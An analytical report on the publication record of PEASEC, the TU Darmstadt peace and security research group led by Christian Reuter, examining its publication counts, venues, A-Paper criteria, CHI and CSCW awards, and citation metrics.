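# PEASEC's publication record, venues and standing in HCI and security research

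## What PEASEC is, how much it publishes and where

PEASEC (Science and Technology for Peace and Security) is a research group in the computer science department of TU Darmstadt in Germany. Christian Reuter has led it since it began in 2017. The group combines human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, with IT security and peace research. Its peace research is mostly technical, using natural science and computer science to study and reduce the risks of war. The group's subjects include warning apps, fake news, the reporting of online hate speech, privacy tools, computer emergency response teams, undersea data cables, autonomous weapons and farming.

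The oldest of these subjects, which Reuter brought from the University of Siegen, is crisis informatics, the study of how people and organisations use information technology in disasters and emergencies. The best single record of those years is the page *Christian Reuter 0001* in dblp, an open computer science bibliography (the number distinguishes Reuter from three namesakes). The Siegen papers first cover how power companies, fire brigades and police can work together during a long blackout, and then what citizens post on social media during floods and how emergency services could use those posts. Reuter's doctoral thesis on cooperation between such organisations came out as a book in 2015. Reuter received a second doctorate in 2022, from Radboud University in Nijmegen, for work on European attitudes to social media in public safety.

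HCI is common to the three fields, at least in the group's more prominent work. PEASEC (2025) placed 17 publications in its top category for that year. Twelve of them carry the keyword "HCI", seven "Crisis", seven "Peace" and four "Security". A publication can carry several keywords.

In computer science, conference papers can be as serious as journal articles, which readers from other disciplines may not expect. Researchers submit a full paper to a conference, reviewers accept or reject it, and the accepted version is the final publication, not a draft for a later article. The four papers that Reuter and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025 at CHI, the leading HCI conference, are each 16 to 22 pages long. Some conferences publish their papers as journal issues, including CSCW, the main conference on computer-supported cooperative work, and the privacy symposium behind the Proceedings on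 Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PoPETs). dblp therefore lists both under journals. But it is also easy to overrate conference papers, because the term includes four-page workshop contributions, and Reuter's record has many of those.

### Three counts that do not agree

Reuter's biography at a book publisher gives around 400 publications. dblp had 239 entries for him on 26 February 2026: 73 journal articles, 146 conference papers, 15 preprints, two books, two book chapters and one edited volume. PEASEC's annual reviews list 55 items from the group for 2025 and 58 for 2024 (PEASEC, 2024). The reviews' opening letters give "over 50" for 2025 and "over 60" for 2024, although the 2024 review lists only 58.

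These figures measure different things, as the 2025 list shows. Its heading gives 55 items, though a recount finds 56. Reuter is an author of 30, and dblp has 16 of those under the same year. The missing 14 include articles in *Geopolitics* and *Global Society*, an editorial in a German peace research journal, two book chapters, an evidence review for the European Commission and two contributions to a German workshop volume that dblp had not yet added. The dblp count covers one person, leaves out most political science and lags a little even within computer science. If the ratio of 30 to 16 held for Reuter's whole career, the 239 entries would correspond to roughly 450 publications. One year is weak evidence, but it makes "around 400" plausible if "publication" has the broad meaning PEASEC gives it.

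How broad is that? The 56 entries for 2025 include:

- seven doctoral theses, five of which appear a second time as books from a commercial publisher, so that seven pieces of work make twelve entries;
- three preprints, two of them under headings for peer-reviewed work;
- policy briefs, a blog post, and a comic about digital security for activists;
- two papers whose only visible link to the group is Ira Helsloot, a guest professor in the summer of 2025. One tests bias training on national risk analysts, the other estimates the danger that unexploded wartime bombs pose to cable layers in the North Sea.

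About 27 of the 55 items on the list are peer-reviewed research papers, which is still a lot for one chair. The rest are theses, preprints, editorials, chapters, workshop announcements and writing for practitioners. Nothing suggests that PEASEC means to mislead by including them, since a group's annual review is supposed to list everything, but the total of 55 is not comparable with another group's count of research papers.

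dblp has its own double counting. Eight of the 15 preprints also appear as published papers, among them CySecBERT, a language model adapted to cybersecurity texts. One conference entry from 2013, on authoring multiplayer games, is probably the work of a namesake who was at a multimedia laboratory in Darmstadt.

The dblp record starts in 2008, nine years before PEASEC existed, so counting all of it would overstate the group's output. Twenty of the 73 journal articles and 59 of the 146 conference papers date from before 2018. The 2018 cutoff is approximate because PEASEC's first months were in 2017, but papers from that year mostly report earlier work. The record has 157 entries from 2018 on, or close to 20 a year.

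Reuter's role in the papers also changed. In 2016, Reuter was first author of 12 of 14 entries. In 2025, Reuter was first author of one of 18 entries and last author of the other 17. The head of a group is usually listed last. The record therefore begins as Reuter's own work and later becomes a fair indication of what the group's doctoral researchers and postdocs publish in computer science.

### The venues

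The table shows the number of dblp entries for each venue in three periods. The periods have almost the same total number of entries, so the columns can be compared directly.

| Venue | To 2017 | 2018–2021 | 2022–Feb 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mensch und Computer (German HCI conference) | 23 | 20 | 10 | 53 |
| – of these, in workshop volumes | 12 | 14 | 9 | 35 |
| Annual conference of the German Informatics Society | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
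| ISCRAM (information systems for crisis response) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Wirtschaftsinformatik (German information systems conference) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| GIL (German conference on computing in agriculture) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| CSCW | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| CHI | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| ECIS (European information systems conference) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| PoPETs | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| ARES (applied security conference) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
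| ACM TOCHI (HCI journal) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ACM Computing Surveys (review journal) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| SOUPS (usable privacy and security) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All dblp entries | 82 | 76 | 81 | 239 |

Reuter has published most often at Mensch und Computer, a national conference that PEASEC helped to host in Darmstadt in 2022. Two thirds of those papers are in workshop volumes, and ten of the 35 workshop entries are introductions to a yearly workshop on safety-critical systems that Reuter has co-organised since 2014. These are signs of service to the German HCI community more than research results. The farming papers come from research on farms that can keep running when the network fails, and nearly all of them are written in German for a German audience.

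Mensch und Computer, the German Informatics Society's conference, ISCRAM and Wirtschaftsinformatik together had 46 of the 82 entries up to 2017, 31 of 76 in the second period and 17 of 81 in the third. Over the same periods, CHI, CSCW and PoPETs rose from four entries to five and then twelve. Journal articles, which in dblp include CSCW and PoPETs papers, rose from 18 in the second period to 35 in the third.

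The change is clearest at ISCRAM, where the Siegen work produced eleven papers up to 2017. In 2018 Reuter, Gerhard Backfried, Marc-André Kaufhold and Fabian Spahr presented a trend analysis there of every ISCRAM paper from 2004 to 2017, which suggests they saw the community as their own. dblp lists two more papers in 2019 but only one since, from 2022. PEASEC also lists one from 2024, on the values of people who prepare for crises. The group now sends most of its crisis research elsewhere. A study of automated warnings in smart homes went to an ACM journal on ubiquitous computing in 2025, and a study of hate speech reporting centres went to CSCW.

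Reuter was already publishing in international HCI venues at Siegen, so this is not simply a climb from regional conferences to international ones. Three of the seven CHI papers and two of the three articles in TOCHI, a leading HCI journal, come from Siegen between 2012 and 2015, and Volkmar Pipek co-authored all five. Reuter then published nothing at CHI for eight years. The 2024 publications are partly a return to a level Reuter had already reached as a member of someone else's team. The privacy research in PoPETs is new under PEASEC, as is first authorship by the group's own junior researchers.

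Reuter's record also misses papers that other members publish without Reuter. For 2024 and 2025, PEASEC's lists add three papers to Reuter's four at CHI, one to Reuter's three at CSCW and one to Reuter's three in PoPETs, which raises the group's total at these top venues from ten to 15. PEASEC led only one of the extra five, a CHI paper that Laura Guntrum wrote alone on how activists in Myanmar used phones and social media after the 2021 military coup. The other four are collaborations in which a PEASEC member is second or third author. The PoPETs paper, on how people who do not use medical data donation apps think about their privacy, is on the list through Ephraim Zimmer, who joined PEASEC as a research associate in the year it appeared.

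By late February, dblp had one entry for 2026, an article by Markus Bayer, Justin Lutz and Reuter in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. It uses large language models to choose which texts a human should label when very few labelled examples exist. The journal covers natural language processing, which is outside the group's three named fields. Bayer's earlier work in this area includes a survey of data augmentation for text classification in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023 and a paper at a computational linguistics conference in 2024.

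### Absent from the four main security conferences

Security researchers tend to judge a group by four conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). dblp lists no paper by Reuter in the main programme of any of them, though it lists two at associated events. It labels a 2021 review of ways to protect users from phishing "SOUPS @ USENIX Security Symposium", but SOUPS is a separate meeting held alongside USENIX Security. A 2024 paper on encrypted communication over several channels appeared at a privacy workshop attached to CCS.

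No other PEASEC members published at any of the four venues without Reuter in 2024 or 2025. A paper at any of them would meet PEASEC's criteria for its top category, and the lists for those two years, which cover everyone in the group, contain none. For earlier years, the dblp record covers only papers with Reuter as an author, so other members may have published there without him.

The kind of security research PEASEC does explains much of this. The four conferences developed around attacks, defences, cryptography and large-scale measurement. PEASEC mostly does usable security, which is research on security and privacy tools that ordinary people can understand and use, and its results are typically findings about people. In one PoPETs paper from 2024, Tom Biselli, Laura Utz and Reuter interviewed 19 people about cookie banners, built a banner whose explanations adapt to how much the user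 knows about privacy, and tested it on 157 participants. Users of the new banner accepted fewer cookies than users of the standard one, and fewer still when the explanations matched their knowledge. In another, Sebastian Linsner and colleagues surveyed 1,011 people about where they worry about sharing personal data, chose to focus on doctors' surgeries, and had 42 participants try a form with a second layer of encryption that only the doctor can open. The encryption is not what is new in this paper. Reviewers at PoPETs, SOUPS or CHI know how to judge an interview study, and those venues also reach the readers who would build on it.

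This explains only part of the gap. All four conferences now accept usable security papers, and some groups in the field publish there regularly, so the choice of PoPETs and CHI partly reflects habit and community. PEASEC also builds tools that collect, sort and summarise threat information for emergency response teams, which is technical work rather than research on users. One 2025 paper compared 196 combinations of clustering algorithms and text representations and found that clustering could cut the volume of incoming reports by more than 90 percent. It could in principle have gone to a technical conference, but it went to an ARES workshop. Related papers went to ARES itself and to journals such as *Computers & Security* and *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*. These are respectable venues for applied work, but security researchers rank ARES and its workshops well below the four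 conferences. On venues alone, PEASEC looks like an HCI group with a strong interest in security, and a security specialist could easily have missed it.

### What counts as an A-Paper

PEASEC marks its better publications as "A-Papers". The rule is a chain of alternatives, and PEASEC already printed it in the review of 2018, so the bar has not moved since. A publication qualifies if it meets at least one of five conditions:

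1. its venue has a grade of A or better in the CORE ranking, an Australian-run grading of computer science conferences from A* (highest) to C;
2. it has at least an A from VHB, the association of German-speaking business professors;
3. it has at least an A from WKWI, a commission of German-speaking information systems researchers;
4. its journal has an impact factor of at least 1;
5. it has at least an A on GI-CSCW, a German list of venues for research on cooperative work.

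Meeting any one condition is enough to earn the label, so the label guarantees only as much as the weakest condition, which is the fourth. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. Many ordinary journals reach an impact factor of 1, which takes an average of one citation per article, but a CORE grade of A is much harder to get.

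PEASEC tags most A-Papers with the condition that qualifies them. The CORE grades below come from these tags.

| Condition tagged | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE A* | 4 | 6 |
| CORE A | 7 | 6 |
| Impact factor only | 4 | 3 |
| None given | 1 | 2 |
| All A-Papers | 16 | 17 |
| "Top-tier" papers in the opening letter | 15 | 18 |

About two thirds of the A-Papers would still qualify under a rule that used CORE alone. The three with no tag are in journals with impact factors above 1, so they probably belong in the "impact factor only" group. No item in either year is tagged VHB, WKWI or GI-CSCW.

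The papers that depend on the impact factor include, in 2024, a study of trust in COVID-19 contact tracing apps in a disaster research journal and an analysis of Chinese, American and EU policy documents on AI in *Cooperation and Conflict*. In 2025 they include an article on the "AI arms race" metaphor in *Geopolitics* and one on women peacebuilders in Cameroon in *Africa Spectrum*. Most of these papers are political science, which CORE does not grade, so a rule based on CORE alone would leave out the peace research that is half of PEASEC's mission. But the impact factor threshold is so low that meeting it shows little about a paper's quality, and the rule gives papers that meet it the same letter grade as a CHI paper.

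The tags also show that someone applies the label by hand. Three articles in *Behaviour & Information Technology* are A-Papers for 2024, but two have a CORE A tag and the third has only the impact factor. Helsloot's two papers are not A-Papers, although both journals have impact factors well above 1. One of the 17 A-Papers for 2025 is an entire special issue on misinformation that Reuter co-edited, and it has the same abstract as the introductory article that already counted for 2024.

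PEASEC does not define "top-tier", the term used in the last row. The figure is most likely the A-Paper count as it stood when the letter was written in December. It cannot be a stricter selection from the A-Papers, at least for 2025, because it exceeds them by one. The lists kept changing after December, and three entries for 2025 have an access date in February 2026.

The A* row is more useful for comparing PEASEC with other HCI groups than either of PEASEC's own figures. It covers CHI, TOCHI, ACM Computing Surveys and the ACM's ubiquitous computing journal, and it rises from four papers to six. Two of the six in 2025 are CHI papers with first authors from other groups. PEASEC led four A* papers in each year.

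## Paper awards and who earned them

PEASEC reports five paper awards for 2023 to 2025: best papers at CHI in 2023 and 2024, a best paper at CSCW in 2024, and two honourable mentions at CHI in 2025. These are stronger evidence than the A-Paper label, which PEASEC gives to its own work, because conference committees picked the winners. But PEASEC led only two of the five papers, while the Secure Mobile Networking Lab (SEEMOO), another group in the same department, led the other three.

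ACM CSCW includes the CSCW award in its own list, *Paper Awards and Recognitions*. Reports of the four CHI awards come from the winning groups and their university. There is no particular reason to doubt these reports, because CHI publishes its winners and a false claim would be easy to expose.

### How CHI and CSCW choose winners

CHI divides its submissions by subject among subcommittees, whose associate chairs oversee the reviewing. In *Best Paper and Honorable Mention Awards at CHI 2025*, that year's awards chairs, Vogel and Ciolfi (2025), described the selection process. After the acceptance decisions in January, they looked for two volunteers among each subcommittee's associate chairs. They gave each subcommittee a quota in proportion to the papers it had handled. They then sorted its accepted papers, first by nominations from the associate chairs who had reviewed them and next by scores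 for originality, quality and significance. The shortlist included every nominated paper and was at least one and a half times the quota. The two volunteers could consult all the reviews and the papers themselves. Papers they agreed on received the award, up to the quota. Otherwise the awards chairs decided.

An award is therefore the opinion of a handful of specialists soon after acceptance, and says nothing about whether anyone later used the result.

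CHI 2025 received 5,014 complete submissions, up from 4,046 in 2024 and 3,182 in 2023. It accepted 1,249 of them, while CHI 2024 accepted 1,060, or 26.4 percent by its own count. CHI 2025 gave out 50 best paper awards and 201 honourable mentions, together 5 percent of submissions, with 1 percent reserved for best papers. At the same 1 percent rate, CHI would have given about 32 best paper awards in 2023 and 40 in 2024.

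At CSCW, reviewers and associate chairs nominate papers and a separate committee scores them without knowing who wrote them. According to ACM CSCW, best papers make up 1 percent of submissions and honourable mentions another 3 percent. These shares are approximate, since ACM CSCW's *Awards* (2023) lists nine best papers and 14 honourable mentions rather than the 27 that a one-to-three ratio would give. None of the listed papers is from PEASEC.

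### The two papers PEASEC led

Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues (2024) won an award at CHI 2024 for *‘We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media’*, a study of what computer emergency response teams need from a tool that gathers threat information from many sources. These teams monitor cyber threats and warn authorities, businesses and citizens. From 2021 to 2023, the researchers went through three rounds of interviewing, building and testing. They held 25 interviews with staff from twelve organisations, nine of them response teams, then four design workshops and 25 test sessions.

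Some interviewees spent up to two hours a day checking manufacturers' websites and security notices by hand, and the same information often appeared in several places. The researchers derived 16 main requirements and built a dashboard that shows security notices, known vulnerabilities, technical traces of attacks and social media posts side by side. Testers liked having the sources in one place and searching them all at once. Several still found the amount of information overwhelming, although the dashboard was meant to reduce that problem. The paper ends with eight design heuristics, such as linking related items across sources.

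The study provides good evidence of what response teams want but much weaker evidence that the dashboard helps them. Twenty-two of the 25 testers explored the dashboard freely instead of doing set tasks, so the study did not measure time saved or threats caught. Three testers were researchers. Two planned features, an automatic credibility rating and an approval system for warnings, were not ready in time. These limitations are not unusual for a design case study, and the study probably won the award in large part because of its three years of access to a small, busy profession.

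The first of the 2025 honourable mentions went to *Towards Youth-Sensitive Hateful Content Reporting*, a study of why young people do not report hateful content online. Bäumler, Bader and colleagues (2025) ran eight focus groups in Darmstadt with 47 participants, 40 of them aged 14 to 17 and the rest young adults, recruited through a school, a youth centre and an LGBTQIA+ organisation. Participants described nine barriers to reporting. The most common complaint about social media platforms was that they do not enforce their own rules (16 participants), followed by poor or missing feedback on reports (12). Reports can also go to the police or to independent reporting centres, but 18 participants cited not knowing about these options as a barrier, and 17 did not want to interrupt their social media use. Thirty-seven had reported something to a platform before, and only one had used an independent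 channel.

The counts show which complaints came up, but not how common they are among young Germans. The sample comes from one city, and Bäumler and colleagues acknowledge that in most groups a few talkative participants led the discussion and others echoed them. They could not recruit queer adolescents, so they recruited young adults instead. The finding about independent channels is still useful because Germany relies on reporting centres that hardly any of these participants had used.

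All four authors of each paper gave PEASEC as their affiliation, and Reuter is last author of both.

### The three papers SEEMOO led

The CHI 2023 winner is about FIDO2, a set of standards for logging in without a password. A device stores a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the website, so there is no password to steal. The key can be in the phone, where a fingerprint unlocks it, or in a small external token that the user holds against the phone. In *FIDO2 the Rescue?*, Würsching, Putz and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in a lab study with 87 participants, randomly assigning 45 to the fingerprint and 42 to the token. Participants registered and logged in on a mock website, then completed a questionnaire.

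Both methods scored very well on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, with medians of 95 for the fingerprint and 90 for the token. The difference was not statistically significant. Acceptance was slightly higher for the fingerprint. Across eleven types of account, the median share of participants who said they would probably use their method was about 70 percent. However, 81 percent of the token group worried about losing or breaking it, and 27 percent of the fingerprint group wondered how they would log in on another device. The study had no password group, and most participants were in their twenties. Sessions took only 15 to 25 minutes, so the study measured first impressions, not whether people would keep using either method.

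*Sounds Good?* (Putz, Haesler and Hollick, 2024), which addresses a related problem, won an award at CSCW. People who meet in person and later want to send each other encrypted messages have to make sure that the contact details they exchange are genuine. Messengers such as Signal let two people check this, but a group of *n* people needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate checks, or 21 for seven people. The researchers built PairSonic, an app whose users hold their phones close together for a few seconds while the phones exchange the details over a direct wireless link and verify them through sound. In a lab study, 45 participants tried PairSonic and an older system, SafeSlinger, which has users do the checking themselves.

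Participants clearly preferred PairSonic, but some felt less secure with it because they associated security with effort and PairSonic required little. This is probably the paper's most interesting result, since it means that an easier security tool can lose some users' trust. The comparison has the usual weakness that PairSonic's inventors tested it against somebody else's system. They also left a detailed security evaluation for other work.

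The other honourable mention in 2025 went to *The User Perspective on Island-Ready 6G Communication* (Janzen, Putz and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 857 adult smartphone users in large German cities. After the 2021 floods in Germany's Ahr valley, parts of the valley had no internet for days or weeks. 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, does not exist yet, but it might keep a local network running in such an "island", so that people there could still reach each other and any services with local servers. Participants saw a comic about an earthquake in their own city and were then asked which apps they would want. Demand rose for messengers, news and crisis apps and fell for sports, shopping and travel apps. For some purposes, people preferred their everyday apps to dedicated crisis apps. The researchers used the results to rank services for operators with limited capacity,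 and emergency calls, official alerts and messengers were among the most critical. These are stated preferences about an imagined emergency, and the sample leaves out rural areas like the Ahr valley.

### Whose awards are they?

| Award | Paper | Led by | PEASEC authors | SEEMOO authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI 2023 best paper | Würsching and colleagues | SEEMOO | 1 | 3 |
| CHI 2024 best paper | Kaufhold and colleagues | PEASEC | 4 | 0 |
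| CSCW 2024 best paper | Putz and colleagues | SEEMOO | 1 | 2 |
| CHI 2025 honourable mention | Bäumler and colleagues | PEASEC | 4 | 0 |
| CHI 2025 honourable mention | Janzen and colleagues | SEEMOO | 1 | 4 |

Steffen Haesler is the PEASEC author on the 2023 and CSCW papers, and Marc-André Kaufhold is the PEASEC author on the 6G paper. Reuter is not an author on any of the three. Matthias Hollick, who heads SEEMOO, is the last author on all three.

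PEASEC still has a decent case for listing these awards, since a joint paper belongs to everyone who wrote it and universities normally let each group count it. The collaboration also went beyond shared authorship. In *Best Paper Award for Study on Smartphone Authentication* (2023), TU Darmstadt describes the login study as joint work by SEEMOO, PEASEC, the 6G research project Open6GHub and emergenCITY, a research centre on crisis-proof cities. emergenCITY, in which both PEASEC and SEEMOO took part, gave the same paper its own collaboration award that year. The 6G survey depends on knowing how people use apps in disasters, which is PEASEC's oldest subject and Kaufhold's speciality.

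PEASEC's *emergenCITY Collaboration Award 2023 for the CHI-Paper on Platform vs. Roaming Authentication* gives each author's group correctly, but its shorter announcements do not make clear that another group led the work. PEASEC called the login paper "our study" in 2025 and listed the 6G survey under "Honorable Mention Papers of PEASEC", with Kaufhold as third author, although he is fourth of five in the published paper. PEASEC also credited the CSCW award to "our team" in its review of 2024.

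SEEMOO also claims these awards, and its claim is at least as strong as PEASEC's. It announced the 2023 winner as "our paper" and claimed the 2024 award in *We won the Best Paper Award at ACM CSCW 2024*. The code for PairSonic is in SEEMOO's public repository, according to *PairSonic* (2024), a short paper that accompanied a demonstration of the app. Florentin Putz is an author of all three papers, and Leon Janzen, who published as Leon Würsching until 2023, is first author of two. Three awards in three years is a strong record, but it belongs mainly to SEEMOO's work in usable security.

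Splitting each award equally among a paper's authors gives PEASEC about 2.8 of the five. This method is crude because it credits the fourth author as much as the first. The better count for judging the group's own research is two awards, one best paper and one honourable mention.

### What two mentions among four papers are worth

PEASEC described its two honourable mentions in 2025 as "among the top 5% of submissions". This is correct, but the conference rejects three quarters of submissions, and roughly one in five accepted papers gets an award.

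PEASEC counted four CHI papers that year. Official figures show 251 awards among 1,249 accepted papers, a rate of 20.1 percent. If every paper has that chance of an award, independently of the others, a group with four papers has a 41 percent chance of winning none, a 41 percent chance of winning exactly one, and an 18 percent chance of winning two or more. An average group with four papers would therefore win at least two awards, as PEASEC did, about once in five or six years.

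The rate also depends on the subject. CHI 2025 accepted 18.4 percent of submissions on games and 32 percent of those on specific application areas, but award quotas were based on the number of papers each subcommittee handled. An accepted paper on games therefore had a better chance of an award than one on applications. If all four papers had been in one subcommittee, the answer could range from about 12 to 30 percent, depending on the subcommittee.

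Using more than one year is fairer, since 2025 stands out because of the double award. PEASEC counted seven CHI papers in 2024 and 2025, and three won awards. If each paper had a one-in-five chance of an award, three or more of the seven would win about 15 percent of the time. PEASEC led five of the seven papers and two of the three winners. At the same rate, two or more of five papers would win about 26 percent of the time. Best paper awards are rarer. About 40 of the 1,060 papers accepted in 2024 received one, so a group with three papers, as PEASEC had, would win at least one by chance about 11 percent of the time.

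PEASEC has done better than the average CHI group, but on so few papers that luck could easily explain it. The average is also high, since all these papers had already passed a selection that rejects three quarters of submissions. *All Awards Rank*, an unofficial tally for CHI 2025, ranks the University of Washington first with 14 awards, though that is a whole university and PEASEC is one chair.

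### Other awards, and other subjects

The emergenCITY prize is the only known smaller paper award, and it went to a paper that had already won at CHI. No further awards for PEASEC are known from CHI 2026, CSCW 2025 or 2026, ISCRAM, ECIS or Wirtschaftsinformatik. Older awards from the last three could be missing, because smaller conferences keep less complete records of their prizes.

None of the five awarded papers concerns arms control or military technology. The 6G survey touches on war only because Germany's network regulator includes armed conflict among the threats to telecommunications. PEASEC announced three CHI papers for 2024. Laura Guntrum's study of activists in Myanmar was the closest to peace research, but the award went to the paper on emergency response teams. Arms control specialists would not look for new work or review it at CHI and CSCW, so the lack of prizes there is not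 evidence about the quality of PEASEC's technical peace research.

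## How often the work is cited, and for what

A copy of Reuter's Google Scholar profile from spring 2026 shows 6,065 citations and an h-index of 38, meaning that at least 38 of Reuter's publications have at least 38 citations each. That is a strong record for someone whose dblp entries begin in 2008, and it cannot rest on one or two highly cited papers. However, some of it predates PEASEC, and another database lists fewer than a quarter as many citations.

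### Why the totals differ

In April 2024, Christian Reuter's profile on Scinapse, a database of research papers, listed 1,423 citations and an h-index of 19. Two years of growth cannot explain the gap between that count and the later figure of 6,065, because Reuter would have needed 4,642 new citations in that time, more than three times as many as Scinapse had recorded for the previous sixteen years.

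Scinapse seems to be missing few of Reuter's own papers. It listed 196, and dblp, which adds about 20 of his entries a year, would have had roughly 200 at the time. Scinapse probably lacks many of the documents that cite him. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks scholarly, including theses, preprints, project reports and books, which databases that depend on publishers' records tend to miss. The difference between the two citation counts is likely to be larger than usual for Reuter because he publishes so much in German.

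The difference between the h-indices is easier to explain than the difference between the totals. An author's h-index tends to grow with the square root of the citation total, so a fourfold gap in citations should produce a twofold gap in the h-index, as it does in the two profiles. A total of 1,423 citations could not give an h-index of 38, because that requires at least 38 papers with 38 citations each, or 1,444 citations. Scholar's figures are the better guide to how much Reuter's work is cited today, although Scholar counts citations liberally. When comparing researchers, using the same database for everyone matters more than which database is used.

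Names and versions cause smaller errors. A database that sorts authors by name and university could easily merge Reuter with the namesake who was also in Darmstadt. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, 2021) was first posted as a preprint in July 2021, reached its sixth version in September 2022, and appears in a 2023 volume of *ACM Computing Surveys*. A database that treats the preprint and the article as two works splits the citations between them, and one that recognises only the article misses citations to the preprint.

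### Whose citations are they?

A similar copy of Marc-André Kaufhold's profile shows 3,162 citations. Kaufhold is a postdoc at PEASEC who, according to PEASEC, also stood in as professor of knowledge engineering at TU Darmstadt in the winter of 2024/25. Adding this total to Reuter's would not give PEASEC's total, because Kaufhold and Reuter have written together since their time in Siegen, and each profile counts every citation of a joint paper in full. The data augmentation survey has three authors, Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, so one citation of it appears in three profiles.

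The number of citations to work by either Reuter or Kaufhold is therefore less than the sum, 9,227. If Kaufhold had written everything with Reuter, it would be 6,065. The real number is between the two, probably much nearer the lower figure. The h-indices cannot be added.

Reuter's own citation total is not a total for PEASEC either, because, like the dblp record, it leaves out papers that other members wrote without him and includes his Siegen papers, which have had the longest time to collect citations. Some papers published after the move also belong partly to Siegen. For example, the 2018 review described below lists both authors under the University of Siegen on its title page.

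### The papers that probably lead the list

Neither total shows which papers the citations go to. Judging by age, type and field rather than citation counts, the two most cited are probably a review of social media in emergencies and the data augmentation survey. Four others are likely to be near the top: a second crisis informatics review from 2018, a 2016 survey of emergency service staff in Europe, a 2024 review of tools that help users deal with misinformation, and CySecBERT, the language model for cybersecurity texts. Three of the six papers are about crises, two about processing text and one about misinformation. None is peace research, and none won an award at CHI or CSCW.

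In *Fifteen years of social media in emergencies*, Reuter and Kaufhold (2018) trace the use of social media in emergencies back to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. By 2018 the field had many studies of single events, such as a flood, riot or hurricane, but it was hard to tell which findings held beyond one case. Reuter and Kaufhold look for patterns across the cases and sort uses by who communicates with whom: citizens with each other, authorities with citizens, citizens with authorities, and authorities among themselves. They also describe the roles people take on and how citizens and emergency services regard social media.

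The article's value is that later researchers can cite one source for the history of crisis informatics and place their own studies in its scheme. It contains no new experiment or system. PEASEC's German-language page explaining crisis informatics, *Definition und ausgewählte Publikationen*, also cites the article for its definition of the field.

The data augmentation survey is for a different readership. A program that sorts texts into categories, such as urgent and non-urgent messages, learns from examples that people have labelled, and labelling is slow. Data augmentation creates extra examples by altering existing ones, for instance by replacing words with synonyms or translating a sentence into another language and back. The survey sorts more than 100 such methods into 12 groups and compares how promising they are. These methods are useful to PEASEC because labelled posts are scarce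 when a new crisis begins, but anyone who classifies text can use the survey. Most people who cite it are probably not interested in crises, security or peace, and may not know of PEASEC.

CySecBERT could also collect citations because other researchers can build on the model. Bayer and three colleagues trained an existing language model further on cybersecurity texts while trying to preserve its general language ability. According to the abstract in PEASEC's *Begutachtete Zeitschriften / Peer-reviewed Journals*, a list of the group's journal articles, CySecBERT outperformed the models they compared it with on cybersecurity tasks. A citation from someone who used the model is better evidence of influence than one in a list of background reading, but both count equally in citation totals.

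### Reviews and self-citation

Four of the six papers likely to be cited most are reviews, which usually attract more citations than other papers because an author can cite one review in place of ten studies. PEASEC's citations therefore partly reflect its work organising other people's findings, which is useful and takes a good knowledge of the field to do well. Citations to its other papers are a better guide to whether its own experiments and tools have influenced anyone.

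Self-citation is harder to account for. Google Scholar includes it in its totals, and a group that publishes over 50 items a year has many opportunities to cite itself. If each of Reuter's roughly 400 publications cited two earlier ones with Reuter as an author, that would make 800 self-citations, or 13 percent of the Scholar total. At five each, they would make up a third. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022), one of the peace papers, has about 80 references, including at least two to earlier work from the group. Citing its own work is not improper, since few other people write about the same questions.

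The Stanford/Elsevier list of highly cited researchers accounts for self-citation and differences between fields better than a raw citation total does. It gives self-citation rates and ranks authors within their own fields, according to the University of Stuttgart's *128 of the world's most cited researchers are from Stuttgart* (2025). The list covers more than 236,000 people, drawn from the top 2 percent of each field. For Reuter, the choice of field would matter a lot, because the same total can be ordinary in natural language processing and exceptional in peace research.

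### Two imperfect comparisons

Stefan Katzenbeisser is an IT security researcher at the University of Passau, and Peter Buxmann is an information systems researcher at TU Darmstadt. Their Scinapse profiles, like Reuter's, date from April 2024, when all three had published about the same number of papers. The averages in the table are calculated from Scinapse's totals.

| Scinapse, April 2024 | Reuter | Katzenbeisser | Buxmann |
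|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 196 | 215 | 187 |
| Citations | 1,423 | 2,157 | 1,924 |
| h-index | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Citations per publication | 7.3 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Citations per "lead authored" publication | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Citations per "co-authored" publication | 10.2 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| "Personal impact factor" | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.33 |

Reuter is behind Katzenbeisser and Buxmann on every measure of citations, though not by much on the h-index. This is partly because both began publishing years before Reuter, so their papers have had longer to collect citations, and partly because Reuter's record includes many short workshop papers. If 30 of the 196 papers were workshop papers with no citations, leaving them out would raise the average from 7.3 to 8.6 citations per paper.

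Scinapse's split between lead-authored and co-authored papers probably cannot separate Reuter's own work from the group's. It lists Reuter as lead author on 156 of 196 papers, but Reuter was usually the last author in later years, so Scinapse must be counting many last-authored papers as lead-authored.

If the personal impact factor in the last line is calculated like a journal's, Reuter's recent papers receive only about one citation a year for every nine papers. That is hard to believe for a period that includes the data augmentation survey. Scinapse may have dated the survey to its preprint or missed most of the papers that cite it. Either way, the figure is too doubtful to count against Reuter.

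These comparisons do little more than place Reuter in the same range as two established professors, neither of whom works mainly in crisis informatics or usable security. Amanda Hughes in crisis informatics and Sascha Fahl in usable security would be closer matches in both subject and career length. A ranking of Reuter within either field would have to start with people like them.

### The peace papers

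The share of Reuter's citations that go to his peace research papers is unknown but probably small. Even so, a low count would be weaker evidence against those papers than it seems.

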